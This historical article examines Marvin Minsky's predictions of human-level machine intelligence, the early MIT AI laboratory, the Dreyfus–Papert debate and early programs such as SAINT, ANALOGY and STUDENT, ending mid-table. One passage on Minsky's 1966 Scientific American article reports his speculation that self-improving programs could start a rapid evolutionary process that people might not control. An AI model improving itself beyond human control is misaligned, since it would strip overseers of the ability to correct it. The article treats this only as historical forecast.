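# Marvin Minsky's predictions of human-level machine intelligence

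## Who was Marvin Minsky, and what was artificial intelligence in the 1960s?

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) was an American mathematician and computer scientist who helped found artificial intelligence research and led it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) through the 1960s. In a 1967 textbook he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation ("the 1967 forecast"). In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with the intelligence of an average person in three to eight years ("the *Life* quotation"), but Minsky denied having said it.

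### Minsky's career to 1970

Marvin Minsky was born in New York on 9 August 1927. He earned a bachelor's degree from Harvard in 1950 and a doctorate in mathematics from Princeton in 1954. His early interest was in networks of artificial neurons. In 1951 he built the SNARC, a machine that MIT CSAIL's *Marvin Minsky* describes as the first neural network simulator, and his dissertation treated neural nets as a model of the brain. By the 1960s he had moved to the rival approach, in which a programmer writes symbols and explicit rules for manipulating them.

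Artificial intelligence got its name and its first meeting from a proposal that Minsky co-signed in 1955. John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, wanted to hold a summer workshop on machine intelligence. He recruited Minsky, Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM as co-organisers. They proposed to work from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. According to the National Research Council's history of government support for computing, *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Rockefeller Foundation was sceptical but paid $7,500, and the workshop took place in the summer of 1956.

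According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Marvin Lee Minsky*, Minsky worked at Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre run by MIT, in 1957–58 and joined the MIT faculty in 1958. Other biographies date his time at MIT from 1957, perhaps because they count the Lincoln year. He stayed at MIT for the rest of his career. In 1969 he received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and in 1970 he became director of a separate Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. At the time of the *Life* article he was 43 and had about as much standing in the field as anyone.

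### When the laboratory began

Reference works give founding dates for the MIT laboratory that run from 1957 to 1970, mostly because the dates refer to different things. The best single document is a letter to staff of 25 January 1971, in which Wiesner (1971), then MIT's provost, announced the "formal establishment" of the laboratory. He dated the research group itself to 1958. The group belonged first to MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, then to the Computation Center, and from 1963 to Project MAC, a large computing project described below.

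Many biographies date the "laboratory" to 1959, referring to this same small group. *A Marriage of Convenience* (Chiou, Music and colleagues, 2001), a student history based on interviews with former members, also uses 1959, although one interviewee, Joel Moses, put the founding at "about 1958". The National Research Council gives September 1957 in one passage and 1958 in another. 1958 looks the safest date, since Wiesner was writing only thirteen years after the event and had directed the laboratory that first housed the group.

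The project started small. McCarthy remembered a verbal agreement with Wiesner for a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch, in return for supervising some mathematics students. Moses told a similar story, in which a conversation in a corridor led to $50,000 in funding.

The year 1970 is when the group separated from Project MAC. Wiesner's letter evidently announced the separation after it had happened, because a funding proposal from December 1970 already has the new laboratory's name on its title page. Minsky's co-director was Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had spent five years studying child development with the psychologist Jean Piaget. McCarthy had left for Stanford in the early 1960s.

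### Programs and heuristic programming

In the 1960s, programmers worked out a program's instructions by hand, and apart from some experiments with learning, the program contained only what they had thought to include. Present-day AI systems acquire most of their abilities from large amounts of data.

Writing a program was slow. Programmers usually relied on batch processing, in which they punched instructions into cards and gave them to an operator, who ran them with everybody else's. The programmer came back later for the results, found the mistake and started again. Jerome Saltzer, an engineer interviewed by Chiou and colleagues, said that AI work needed "a dozen interactions an hour rather than one a day". McCarthy's solution was time-sharing, which lets several people at separate terminals share one machine. Computers were too expensive to buy one for each researcher. An IBM 709 cost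 $3 million when it came out in 1957, and a megabyte of memory for Minsky's group later cost about $400,000.

Minsky's 1961 survey of the field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, begins with problems that are "well defined", meaning that there is a systematic way to tell whether a proposed solution is acceptable. He observed that all such problems are trivial in one sense, because a machine can generate every possible solution and test each in turn, and will eventually find a solution if one exists.

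The difficulty is the number of possibilities. Minsky cited estimates of 10^40 move choices for a full search of checkers and 10^120 for chess. The chess figure assumes about a thousand ways to play each move and its reply, and about forty such pairs in a game, which gives 1,000^40, or 10^120, possible games. Minsky added that even a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy would take impossibly long, so faster hardware alone would never be enough.

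Programmers therefore had to give the machine a way to ignore most of the possibilities. In a game with 30 legal moves at each turn, looking ten turns ahead means examining 30^10 sequences, about 590 trillion. If a rule of thumb picks out the five most promising moves at each turn, the total falls to 5^10, just under ten million, but the program may never examine the best move.

Such a rule is called a heuristic, and heuristic programming means writing programs that solve problems with rules of thumb that usually help but are not guaranteed to work. Minsky therefore held that a heuristic program must work well on a variety of problems but may be excused for failing on some. He also warned against using "heuristic" to mean the opposite of "foolproof", since an unreliable method may not help at all.

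This way of working made the field hard to forecast. Each advance depended on a person finding good rules for a particular kind of problem, and there was no trend in that to extrapolate. If speed had been the only obstacle, a forecaster could at least have extrapolated from improvements in computers, but Minsky had ruled out that possibility in 1961.

### Toy problems and human-level machine intelligence

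By 1970 the method had worked well enough for its limits to be fairly clear. That December, Minsky and Papert (1970) wrote in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* that programming a computer to solve hard technical problems had become "almost routine", provided that the necessary knowledge could be put in a restricted form. They called problems that need little or no contact with the rest of reality "toy" problems. Their main examples were puzzles and games, though they noted that some toy problems are quite practical. They judged that AI techniques for toy problems were generally "quite advanced by human performance standards".

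A toy problem is a task simplified so that a program needs almost no knowledge of the rest of the world. It can still be hard for people. Chess is a toy problem because its rules fit on a page and nothing outside them affects who wins. Understanding a children's story is not, because the reader has to know that people want things, that objects fall, that a present should be a surprise, and much else that authors leave unstated. In later life, Minsky's favourite example of such knowledge was that you can pull something with a string but cannot push it. Minsky and Papert wrote that once a task called for an understanding of space, time, economics or people's desires, the programs of 1970 "hardly approach the competence of a small child".

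Researchers kept the two kinds of problem apart because success on one was weak evidence about the other. If a program played a respectable game of checkers, its programmer had found good rules for checkers. In 1970, nobody yet knew whether a person could write down everything a small child knows and get a machine to find the relevant piece at the right moment.

The more ambitious goal had been there from the start. Minsky said in 2010, in NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, that the dream at Dartmouth had been "to build something that could do everything we do". That is close to the idea of human-level machine intelligence, which means a machine that can do roughly all the mental work an ordinary person can.

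"Artificial intelligence" was a looser term. McCarthy's 1955 definition, reproduced by the Computer History Museum, requires only that a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. A program that only solves calculus problems can satisfy it. In *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition*, a short memoir of 1983, Minsky offered a similar definition for outsiders and pointed out a problem with it. His student James Slagle wrote a program in 1960 that solved college calculus problems. It counted as AI because the problems seemed to need intelligence, but they seemed to need less once Slagle had shown how to solve them. Minsky concluded that "intelligence" refers to the part of thinking that nobody yet understands, so its meaning shifts as people learn more.

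Minsky was content with that as a description of a science, but it is awkward in a prediction. If the term "artificial intelligence" covers whatever remains mysterious, people may never agree that the problem has been solved.

### ARPA, Project MAC and a very small field

Minsky's first research money came from the US Army, Navy and Air Force. Larger sums came later from ARPA, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the government had created in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. In 1962 ARPA opened an office for computing research under J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who had once taught Minsky. Licklider encouraged the MIT engineer Robert Fano to propose a project that would bring together everyone at the institute interested in computers, and ARPA agreed to fund it with an initial $2.2 million.

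This was Project MAC, which began in 1963. The initials stood for both "Machine-Aided Cognition" and "Multiple-Access Computer", and most of the effort went into the time-sharing systems that the second name describes. Minsky's group received about a third of the budget. The National Research Council puts the whole project's budget at $2.3 million a year, which would make the group's share roughly $770,000, about fifteen times the sum that Moses remembered from the corridor. Minsky himself recalled a million dollars a year in an interview with the Academy of Achievement.

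ARPA's money came with few conditions. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a historian's column in Communications of the ACM, describes the agency as supporting well-connected groups without formal competitive review or any commitment to specific results. Minsky remembered a ten-year "golden age" in which the laboratory chose its own scientific direction and former students of the MIT group succeeded Licklider in Washington.

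The same column argues that the health of artificial intelligence research depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. If so, the field's leaders had a financial motive for optimism, which could help explain both forecasts attributed to Minsky. The argument has some merit, since a handful of officials could have ended the work, but it fits the 1970s better than the 1960s. Sponsors who asked for no particular results had little use for a predicted date, and the 1967 forecast appeared in a textbook, where no grant depended on it. By Minsky's account, ARPA began trying to influence the content of his proposals only in the early 1970s, and Congress restricted the agency to work with direct military relevance in 1973.

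Very few people were in a position to contradict Minsky. He counted three principal laboratories in the mid-1960s: his own at MIT, McCarthy's at Stanford, and that of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. A fourth, at the Stanford Research Institute, followed in 1966. The special interest group for AI within the main American computing society had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. Yet four of the first ten recipients of the Turing Award were Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon, the founders of the three leading laboratories. Because so few researchers held so much prestige, one man's guess could easily be taken for the opinion of the whole field.

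### What makes a forecast checkable

To score a forecast, one needs to know what is supposed to happen, by when, and how confident the forecaster was. Suppose someone had said in 1990 that there was a 70 percent chance of a computer beating the world chess champion in a match under tournament conditions before the end of 1999. That event clearly happened in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. A win in such a match is the resolution criterion, the test fixed in advance for judging whether a forecast came true. If the forecaster had said only that computers would soon "master" chess, supporters and critics could have argued for decades about whether the forecast was right.

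A failed prediction should count for more when the forecaster stated it with more confidence. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 60 percent chance has made a much smaller error than someone who was certain it would. When a forecaster gives no figure, readers usually assume certainty.

In his 1961 survey, Minsky wrote that the world was on the threshold of an era that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence and quite possibly dominate. This hardly counts as a prediction, because he gave no date or test by which it could turn out false in any particular year, and he said immediately afterwards that guessing about the future was not his purpose.

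The 1967 forecast is more specific, since it has an event and a rough deadline. But it has no test for "substantially solved" and no probability, and a generation has no agreed length. The *Life* quotation, which Minsky denied making, is easier to score because its dates are much more precise. Counted from the date of the magazine, three to eight years means between November 1973 and November 1978, and the standard of comparison is an average human being. It also lacks a probability and an agreed test, but the lack of a test matters less here because no machine of the 1970s came close enough to make the verdict doubtful.

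## What did Minsky predict in print, and on what grounds?

Minsky made three undisputed forecasts in the 1960s: in discussions at MIT in 1961, in a September 1966 magazine article, and in a 1967 textbook that people still quote. He hedged the first two much more than the last.

### The MIT discussions of 1961

At a 1961 MIT lecture series on computers, Minsky said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, quotes the remark along with Minsky's belief that Herbert Simon and his colleagues shared the view.

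Simon had made a bolder prediction in 1957, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Minsky allowed much more time. He was 33, and an American man of that age could expect to live to about 70, so "our lifetime" ran to roughly the end of the century. He also said "may", which he could have said honestly even if he put the chance at one in ten. But surpassing people in general intelligence is harder than what he predicted six years later.

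The sharpest exchange followed a lecture by John Pierce, executive director of research at Bell Laboratories. Pierce first admitted that he was no computer expert, then went through the limitations of the AI programs of the day. McCarthy objected that Pierce's picture was "static" because it was based on present computers and on practices, some of them already obsolete. Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted" and replied to McCarthy's points one by one.

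Minsky then said that in about two years people had got the IBM 704, a large scientific computer of 1954, to solve problems an order of magnitude harder than before. He thought a 704 with a larger memory could possibly be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas", though he doubted it. He also offered two bets, that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a human and that it could eventually do the same with handwriting.

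Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" and asked whether he would live that long. He complained that people enjoy talking about future events that nobody can prove will not happen. His objection was fair. Neither bet had a date, and the words "if properly programmed" meant Minsky could never lose, since he could always attribute a failure to nobody having found the right program yet.

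Claude Shannon, who had organised the Dartmouth workshop with Minsky, took a position between the two. He described a chart on which his friend Edward Moore, a mathematician, had arranged computer scientists by how closely they thought machines resembled brains. Moore had put Shannon slightly on the believers' side of centre, and Shannon put Pierce almost exactly at the centre. Shannon agreed that a computer could in principle imitate the brain, if the brain is a machine, but he doubted that the computers of 1961 were the right kind of machine to do it. Two years later he wrote that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose.

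Minsky was more cautious in his written survey of the same year, where he declined to guess about the future. In *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, the computer scientist Mitchell describes the survey as a status report on a field four years old.

### The Scientific American article of 1966

Minsky's article "Artificial Intelligence" appeared in *Scientific American* in September 1966. It introduced general readers to four programs, which played checkers, solved algebra problems stated in English, completed geometric analogies and picked out the objects in a scene. Its forecast was about programs that improve themselves. The magazine reprinted the forecast fifty years later in *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*.

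Minsky reasoned that a program could improve itself substantially only if it partly understood how it solved problems and could recognise an improvement. He saw no inherent reason why a machine could not do both. Given a model of its own workings, it could treat self-improvement as one more problem to solve. He judged existing programs "not quite smart enough" because they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement, he predicted, "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin, and people might or might not keep control of the result.

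Minsky gave no date. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke quoted a longer passage by him in Playboy's *The Mind of the Machine* (1968). The passage evidently comes from the same article, since its last sentence matches the magazine's extract word for word. In it, Minsky wrote that "it is hard to say how close we are to this threshold", but he thought it unreasonable to suppose that machines would become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop.

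The British mathematician I.J. Good had also written, in 1959, that a good enough machine could design a better one and so set off an "explosion". In 1962 Good guessed that this would happen in 1978, but Minsky committed himself to much less.

Minsky found the distance hard to judge in 1966 and was sure of a deadline in 1967, but the two statements can be consistent. He could have been unsure how many years it would take and still certain that it would happen within a generation, which usually means twenty to thirty years.

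### The 1967 forecast in full

The forecast is on page 2 of Minsky (1967), *Computation*, a textbook on the mathematical theory of what machines can compute. Minsky had used earlier versions at MIT for several years, and he wrote that first- and second-year students had no difficulty with the material. The book requires little mathematics beyond high-school algebra. The forecast was therefore part of an introduction for students and came with no research plan.

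Minsky began by telling readers that they were living through a technological revolution, "the mechanization of intellectual processes". He listed its beginnings as machines that played games or learned to play them, and machines that handled abstract mathematics and ordinary language. He was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". The same sentence continues with the famous words "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

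Most readers know a shorter version. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, for example, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1992), an early and persistent critic of artificial intelligence, joins "within a generation" directly to "the problem of creating" without marking the omission.

The missing words, "I am convinced," make the forecast stronger, because they show that Minsky was not just suggesting a possibility, as he had in 1961. He gave no figure, but few people would say they were convinced of something they thought only 60 percent likely, so it is fair to score the forecast as a near-certainty.

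They also make the event less sweeping. "Few compartments" allows for exceptions, and it gives "substantially solved" a rough meaning: machines will have entered most kinds of intellectual work. Minsky did not say that one machine would do all of it. Many specialised programs could together fulfil his prediction without amounting to human-level machine intelligence.

It is unclear what counts as inside "the machine's realm". If a machine only has to perform a task to some degree, games, mathematics and language were already inside, because Minsky had just listed them. If it has to perform about as well as a person, almost everything was still outside. The second reading is more natural, because he called the existing programs only "the beginnings".

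In the book's preface, however, Minsky said that nobody could write a reliable book on what computers can and cannot do, because science still lacked the tools to analyse such machines and the methods known so far were "developing much too rapidly to allow a useful interpretation and interpolation of results". If that was true, it is hard to see how anyone could judge how far those methods would advance in a generation.

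His reasons are spread across his own writing and that of Papert, his closest collaborator. Together they form an argument that is easy to find persuasive. A generation seems like plenty of time if no law of logic stands in the way, programs are already taking over one intellectual task after another, existing computers are nearly powerful enough, and the missing knowledge is a set of facts that a team could write down.

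### No limit in principle

The textbook's central idea is the effective procedure, a set of instructions so exact that a machine could follow them without judgement. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine, given the right instructions, can do the work of any other machine of its kind. Such a machine is called universal, and an ordinary computer is one, except that its memory is finite.

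Turing's theory also shows that no program can correctly predict, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, a programmer could build a second one that uses the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite. The second program would run forever if the prediction was "stops" and stop if the prediction was "runs forever", so the first program would be wrong either way.

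Minsky wrote in the preface that there is "no reason to suppose machines have any limitations not shared by man". Turing's result does not contradict him, because nobody has shown that people can answer the question for every program either. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in a 1961 book that machine intelligence would conflict with a related theorem by Kurt Gödel about the limits of formal proof. As Muehlhauser replies, human brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, so it gives no reason to think that machines cannot be intelligent too.

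Minsky's premise is still sound. A computer with enough memory could run a program for intelligence if such a program exists, but the mathematics that guarantees this gives no estimate of how long people will need to find one. Shannon had made much the same point at MIT in 1961, when he attached two qualifications to the universal machine. A machine that imitates another usually runs far more slowly. More importantly, somebody has to describe exactly what the machine should imitate, and Shannon said "this we cannot do" for the human brain.

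Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a draft memo from Minsky's group, sorted the possible obstacles to machine intelligence into four kinds. "Turing barriers" are things that no finite machine can do. "Theory barriers" come from what people do not yet know. "Economic barriers" stop researchers from trying ideas that would need, for instance, a hundred person-years of programming, and "people barriers" come from the shortage of talented researchers. Computability theory suggests that the first kind does not stand between machines and human abilities, but a forecast for the next generation depends on the other three.

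Papert thought that money and people mattered most in building a "mildly intelligent robot". He believed that intelligence comes from knowledge and definable operations on knowledge. On that view, an intelligent system has to be large, and small experiments will not produce one. Someone who agreed could reasonably expect researchers to solve the problem once sponsors funded the work, and Minsky's sponsors were funding it in 1967.

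### From one program to the next

Minsky's list of beginnings also suggests an argument from experience. *Semantic Information Processing* (Minsky, 1968) collected several of the programs that had encouraged him, including Bertram Raphael's SIR, which dealt with understanding language, and Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, which solved algebra problems stated in English. Each did something that people had thought required intelligence. If one graduate student could bring a new ability within a machine's reach in a few years, a generation of students might leave few out of reach.

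This reasoning also appealed to outsiders. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, a report for *Fortune*, Burck (1964) wrote that a close look at the programs showed why it was "easy to make sweeping projections" about intelligent machines. He added that the researchers had hard work ahead.

Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, attacked the argument while it was still new. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a RAND Corporation paper, he claimed that game playing, problem solving and machine translation had each had an early, dramatic success and then run into unexpected difficulty.

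He gave specific examples. In 1957 a chess program for the IBM 704 played two "passable amateur games". Newell, Simon and their colleague J.C. Shaw then wrote a chess program that lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. A program that proved theorems in elementary geometry led its author to predict in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they were not. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, and one of the field's pioneers now called the outlook for high-quality translation without human help "grim".

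Dreyfus thought that the successes had come from two unusual kinds of task. Some need only rote association, such as looking up words one at a time in a mechanical dictionary. Others are small formal systems, such as tic-tac-toe or simple logic, whose rules state everything that matters. Understanding a language or solving a loosely stated problem is different, because what matters depends on a context that nobody has spelled out. Chess was harder because, although its rules are complete, it has far too many possibilities to search. Dreyfus believed that good players rely on a vague awareness of the whole board, which a program could not have.

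Hubert Dreyfus rejected the assumption that all intelligent behaviour lies on one scale, with the existing programs near the bottom and people further up. He wrote that if any movement towards a goal counts as progress, then the first person to climb a tree was already on the way to the moon. He concluded that digital computers were close to the limit of what they could do.

Papert's memo of January 1968 was a long, angry reply to Dreyfus, and its best points were technical. Dreyfus had drawn most of his examples from an anthology published in 1963, so he was judging the field by its first experiments. A newer chess program, by Richard Greenblatt, had since beaten Dreyfus. Papert argued that the earlier chess programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of programming errors, so nobody should draw general conclusions from them.

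He also checked Dreyfus's arithmetic. Dreyfus had treated checkers as easy and chess as hard because, he wrote, a checkers program could explore all possibilities to a depth of "as many as twenty moves". With five choices at each turn, twenty turns give 5^20 sequences, or about 95 trillion. A computer that examined one every microsecond would need three years to choose a move. Checkers programs, like chess programs, had to limit their search, so the distinction between the two games was much less clear than Dreyfus supposed.

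Papert also answered Dreyfus's argument about ambiguity. Dreyfus had argued that a computer reading a sentence would go round in circles, because each word's meaning depends on the context and the context depends on the words. Papert offered two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither fixes x or y by itself, but together they give x = 100 and y = 1, so things that depend on each other need not form a vicious circle. Papert granted that real ambiguity in speech and text was a serious problem for programmers, and said only that Dreyfus had not explained why.

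Papert made the stronger argument about chess, and Deep Blue's victory in 1997 settled the matter. But in the same memo he conceded more about generality than his tone suggests. He compared a program with a single skill to an "idiot savant" and denied that it much resembled an intelligent person. If that is true, counting successful programs of this kind does little to help a forecaster predict when a machine with general intelligence will arrive.

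Minsky later accepted this. In Edge's *Smart Machines* (1996), he said that each expert system worked only for "some single, specialized application" and that none showed common sense. The chess programs could not recognise text, and the theorem-proving programs could not play chess. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's opponents until he read the 1965 paper. He judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, although he found Dreyfus's wording often sloppy.

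McCarthy answered much later than Papert, and more mildly. In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy (1986) called the history given by Dreyfus and his brother Stuart approximately correct as far as it went. He added that his 1958 plan for giving programs common sense had looked difficult from the start, so he had always thought AI would probably be a hard scientific problem. He was recalling this 28 years later, and it fits poorly with the roboticist Hans Moravec's claim, quoted by Muehlhauser, that McCarthy founded his Stanford project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

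### A big enough computer

Minsky's remarks about the 704 suggest that he thought computers were already close to powerful enough but lacked good programs. He never claimed that hardware would solve the problem. But if hardware was not the obstacle, progress depended mainly on programmers, whose numbers were growing.

His bet on printed letters shows why the idea was attractive. The 704 could perform about 12,000 additions a second. Someone reading 240 words a minute takes in about twenty letters a second, so a program that kept pace would have had about 600 additions for each letter. That is tight but not absurd for clean type in a known font. According to Papert, customers could choose among several dozen kinds of print reader by 1968, and the remaining difficulty was making them cheaper than human transcribers. These readers suggested that Minsky had judged the task about right, though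 they did not strictly settle the bet because they were not 704s.

For general intelligence, however, his proviso about "a larger memory" left out how much larger it might have to be. The largest memory that IBM sold for the 704 held 32,768 words of 36 bits, or about 1.2 million bits. Papert's example of equipment that research might need but could not afford was a memory of a billion bits, more than 800 times as large. The 704 was also slow. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung phone from 2015 was about 2.9 million times as fast.

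Papert's defence of the field also undercut Minsky's hunch. He complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from "the puny machines of the first decade", without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. This was a good reply to Dreyfus, but it also meant that a program might have failed because its computer was far too small. Nobody in the 1960s could therefore tell how much of the remaining work was programming.

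Shannon had more doubts about the design of machines than about the size of their parts. Existing computers did one small operation after another, and a single wrong connection could ruin the result, whereas the brain seemed to do many things at once and to survive much damage. In 1961 he suspected that efficient machines for recognising patterns or translating languages would spread each function over many components, so nobody could say what any one component was for. He expected small enough parts within a decade, but thought inventing the design might require "very penetrating insights".

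Dreyfus quoted this passage as support but overstated it. Shannon had said that a different type of computer *may* be necessary, whereas Dreyfus concluded that digital machines by their nature could not cope with ambiguity. Shannon was also fairly hopeful about Minsky's approach. In 1963 he wrote that heuristic programming was in its infancy and that the next ten or twenty years would bring "remarkable advances". Present-day AI systems are much as Shannon guessed, with each ability spread over billions of numbers, but they run on digital computers, which Dreyfus had thought impossible.

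### Counting what a person knows

Predicting a date also requires estimating how much work remains, which Dreyfus had claimed was impossible. He wrote in 1965 that someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, jockey and past performance. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. A machine would never finish checking every such possibility, but if it ignored them, it would sometimes miss what an intelligent person would notice. Dreyfus called this the "infinity of facts".

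Minsky's group thought the number was large but finite. Papert listed what a robot would need to know in order to see, including light, shadow, perspective and the physical laws that keep objects from falling over. He wrote that the list did not go on "to infinity", though it perhaps went beyond what one programmer could achieve with one computer.

In his introduction to *Semantic Information Processing*, Minsky estimated how much knowledge a machine would need. People usually remember the estimate as about 100,000 elements of knowledge for sensible behaviour in ordinary situations and a million for great intelligence. In 1992, Dreyfus recalled the figure as ten million facts.

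All three figures seem manageable in theory. A person who wrote down one fact every five minutes would record about a hundred in a working day and 25,000 in a year of 250 working days.

| Facts | Work for one person | Work for a team of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 years | 10 weeks |
| 1 million | 40 years | 2 years |
| 10 million | 400 years | 20 years |

With enough people, even the largest figure could be reached within a generation. If each fact took ten times as long because someone had to check it against all the others, a team of 20 would still finish a million facts in twenty years. Ten million would take the same team two centuries, or 200 people twenty years.

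Storage would have cost more than labour. At 100 bits per fact, enough for about a dozen letters, ten million facts would fill a billion bits, the same size as Papert's unaffordable memory. At the $400,000 per megabyte that Minsky's group paid, storing them would have cost about $50 million, or at least fifty years of the group's budget. Storing a million facts would have cost $5 million, which a determined sponsor could have found.

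Cyc is the closest thing to a real test. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, started the project in 1984 to put common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and it continued for decades. The usual estimates are roughly tens of millions of statements and well over a thousand person-years of work. That is about 10,000 to 30,000 statements per person-year, close to the rate assumed above. Cyc passed even the highest of the three counts, but it did not acquire the common sense of an ordinary person.

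Getting a machine to find and use the right facts was therefore a bigger problem than the number of facts. Dreyfus went further. In the 1992 edition he argued that common sense is largely know-how, a set of skills for dealing with things and people, and that nobody can turn such skills into a list of statements. On that view, any count of facts is a mistake because it counts the wrong kind of thing. Cyc's history is consistent with his view, but also with the weaker view that the facts were useful and the methods for searching them were poor.

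Papert had at least recognized the search problem. He mocked Dreyfus for imagining that a computer must read a whole list to find one item, since nobody reads an entire telephone directory to find a number. But alphabetical order helps only a person who already knows the name, and the bettor at the racetrack does not know in advance that he should look up "goldenrod". Elsewhere in the same memo, Papert described a mathematical problem closer to the bettor's, which is to find the items in a very large collection that are most similar to a given item, as quickly as possible. He wrote that "almost nothing is known" about how long this must take.

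## What could the MIT programs do by 1970, and what did the laboratory promise?

By 1970 MIT programs could pass a calculus exam, solve puzzles from intelligence tests, do algebra homework in English, play amateur chess and hold a typed conversation about toy blocks. Each worked only in a small domain that its programmer had chosen. In December 1970 Minsky and Papert explained this limit to their sponsor, ARPA, and asked for money to work on it, but they gave no date for human-level machine intelligence.

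### Calculus: SAINT

James Slagle's SAINT, the calculus program of 1960, did symbolic integration. Given a formula, it looked for a second formula whose rate of change is the first. Finding a rate of change takes only fixed rules, but integration is harder because a student has to guess which trick will work. To integrate x·e^(x²), for example, a good student notices that the rate of change of x² is 2x and substitutes u for x². That leaves half of e^u, which is easy to integrate, and the answer is ½e^(x²) plus a constant.

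SAINT worked in much the same way. It compared the problem with a table of standard integrals. If nothing matched, it applied a transformation that might give easier integrals, and treated each of those as a new problem. In *A Heuristic Program that Solves Symbolic Integration Problems in Freshman Calculus*, Slagle reported that SAINT solved 52 of 54 problems from MIT's freshman final exams, taking an average of two minutes each. He rated its performance as about that of a good college freshman.

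SAINT needed surprisingly little search. It created an average of 4.7 subproblems per exam question and left only 0.8 unused, according to Slagle's statistics, which are reproduced in MIT lecture slides (2019). Its success therefore came mostly from the rules Slagle chose. Later in the decade, Joel Moses wrote a stronger integration program, SIN, which he modelled on an expert who usually sees the right method at once. This approach was good for applied mathematics, but it produced no powerful general search method for use in other subjects.

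### Intelligence tests: ANALOGY

Thomas Evans, another of Minsky's students, wrote ANALOGY, a program that answered questions of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these?" In the section "Reasoning by Analogy" of his 2006 book *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky recalled that Evans wrote the program to refute the belief that machines could deal only with precisely defined problems.

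*A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (Evans, 1964) works through an example. Figure A is a triangle with a small rectangle inside it and a dot above. In figure B, the dot is gone and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. Figure C has a Z inside a larger shape, again with a dot above.

The first half of the program split each figure into objects and calculated how they were related, producing statements such as "P2 is inside P3". It also checked which objects matched after turning, resizing or reflecting them. It punched the results onto 15 to 20 cards, and an operator fed these to the second half, which looked for a rule that turned A into B, here "remove the dot and move the inner object to the left of the outer one". It then made the rule just general enough to turn C into exactly one of the answers, here the Z to the left of the larger shape. If several rules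 worked, it picked the one that kept the most detail.

Evans typed each figure into ANALOGY as a list of coordinates and curves, though he thought a fairly simple program could produce these lists from a scanner. The program also had trouble when shapes touched or overlapped. It could separate a triangle from a rectangle if the two appeared apart in another figure of the same problem, but it could not recognise them by shape alone. Its main method required that the step from C to the answer add, remove and match the same numbers of objects as the step from A to B. Evans said that a large majority of the test questions he used met this condition.

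The second half of ANALOGY treated "inside" and "above" as labels and used no geometry, so in principle it could have found analogies in any subject for which someone supplied the objects and relations. That made it more general than SAINT, but the person who supplied the description had already decided which objects and relations mattered.

### Algebra in English: STUDENT

Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT solved the word problems in high-school algebra books. In *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System*, Bobrow (1964) explained that he chose these problems because equations are a good way to store the information in them and programmers already knew how to solve equations. He counted a computer as understanding a subset of English if it accepted sentences from that subset and answered questions based on them, an easy test that STUDENT clearly passed.

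*CARPS, a Program Which Solves Calculus Word Problems* (Charniak, 1968) took STUDENT step by step through the following problem: A car travels 15 miles on a gallon of gas. If the distance between Boston and New York is 250 miles, how many gallons does a trip between New York and Boston use?

STUDENT first labelled certain words, such as verbs and question words. It then matched the second sentence to the pattern "If …, what …" and cut it in two. Next it replaced "is" with an equals sign and treated each long phrase as the name of a single quantity. This gave three equations:

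- X = number of gallons of gas used on trip between New York and Boston
- distance between Boston and New York = 250 miles
- gas consumption of my car = 15 miles per gallon

The equations have no quantity in common, so STUDENT could not solve them. It then looked in a stored glossary under the first words of its phrases and found that distance equals gas consumption times the number of gallons of gas used. To connect this with the problem, it treated two phrases as naming the same thing if the shorter one appeared intact inside the longer one. "Distance" appears in "distance between Boston and New York", and the other two quantities match in the same way. That leaves 250 = 15X, and STUDENT printed 16.66 gallons.

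Charniak pointed out that STUDENT would again print 16.66 gallons if the question asked about a trip between Paris and Peking instead. The longer phrase would still contain "number of gallons of gas used", and the only distance in the problem would still be 250 miles. The two cities are about 5,100 miles apart in a straight line, so the trip would take at least 340 gallons.

His other examples show that the rule could fail in both directions.

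| First phrase | Second phrase | STUDENT's treatment | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the number of guns the Russians have | the number of guns they have | same | yes |
| street light | street | same | no |
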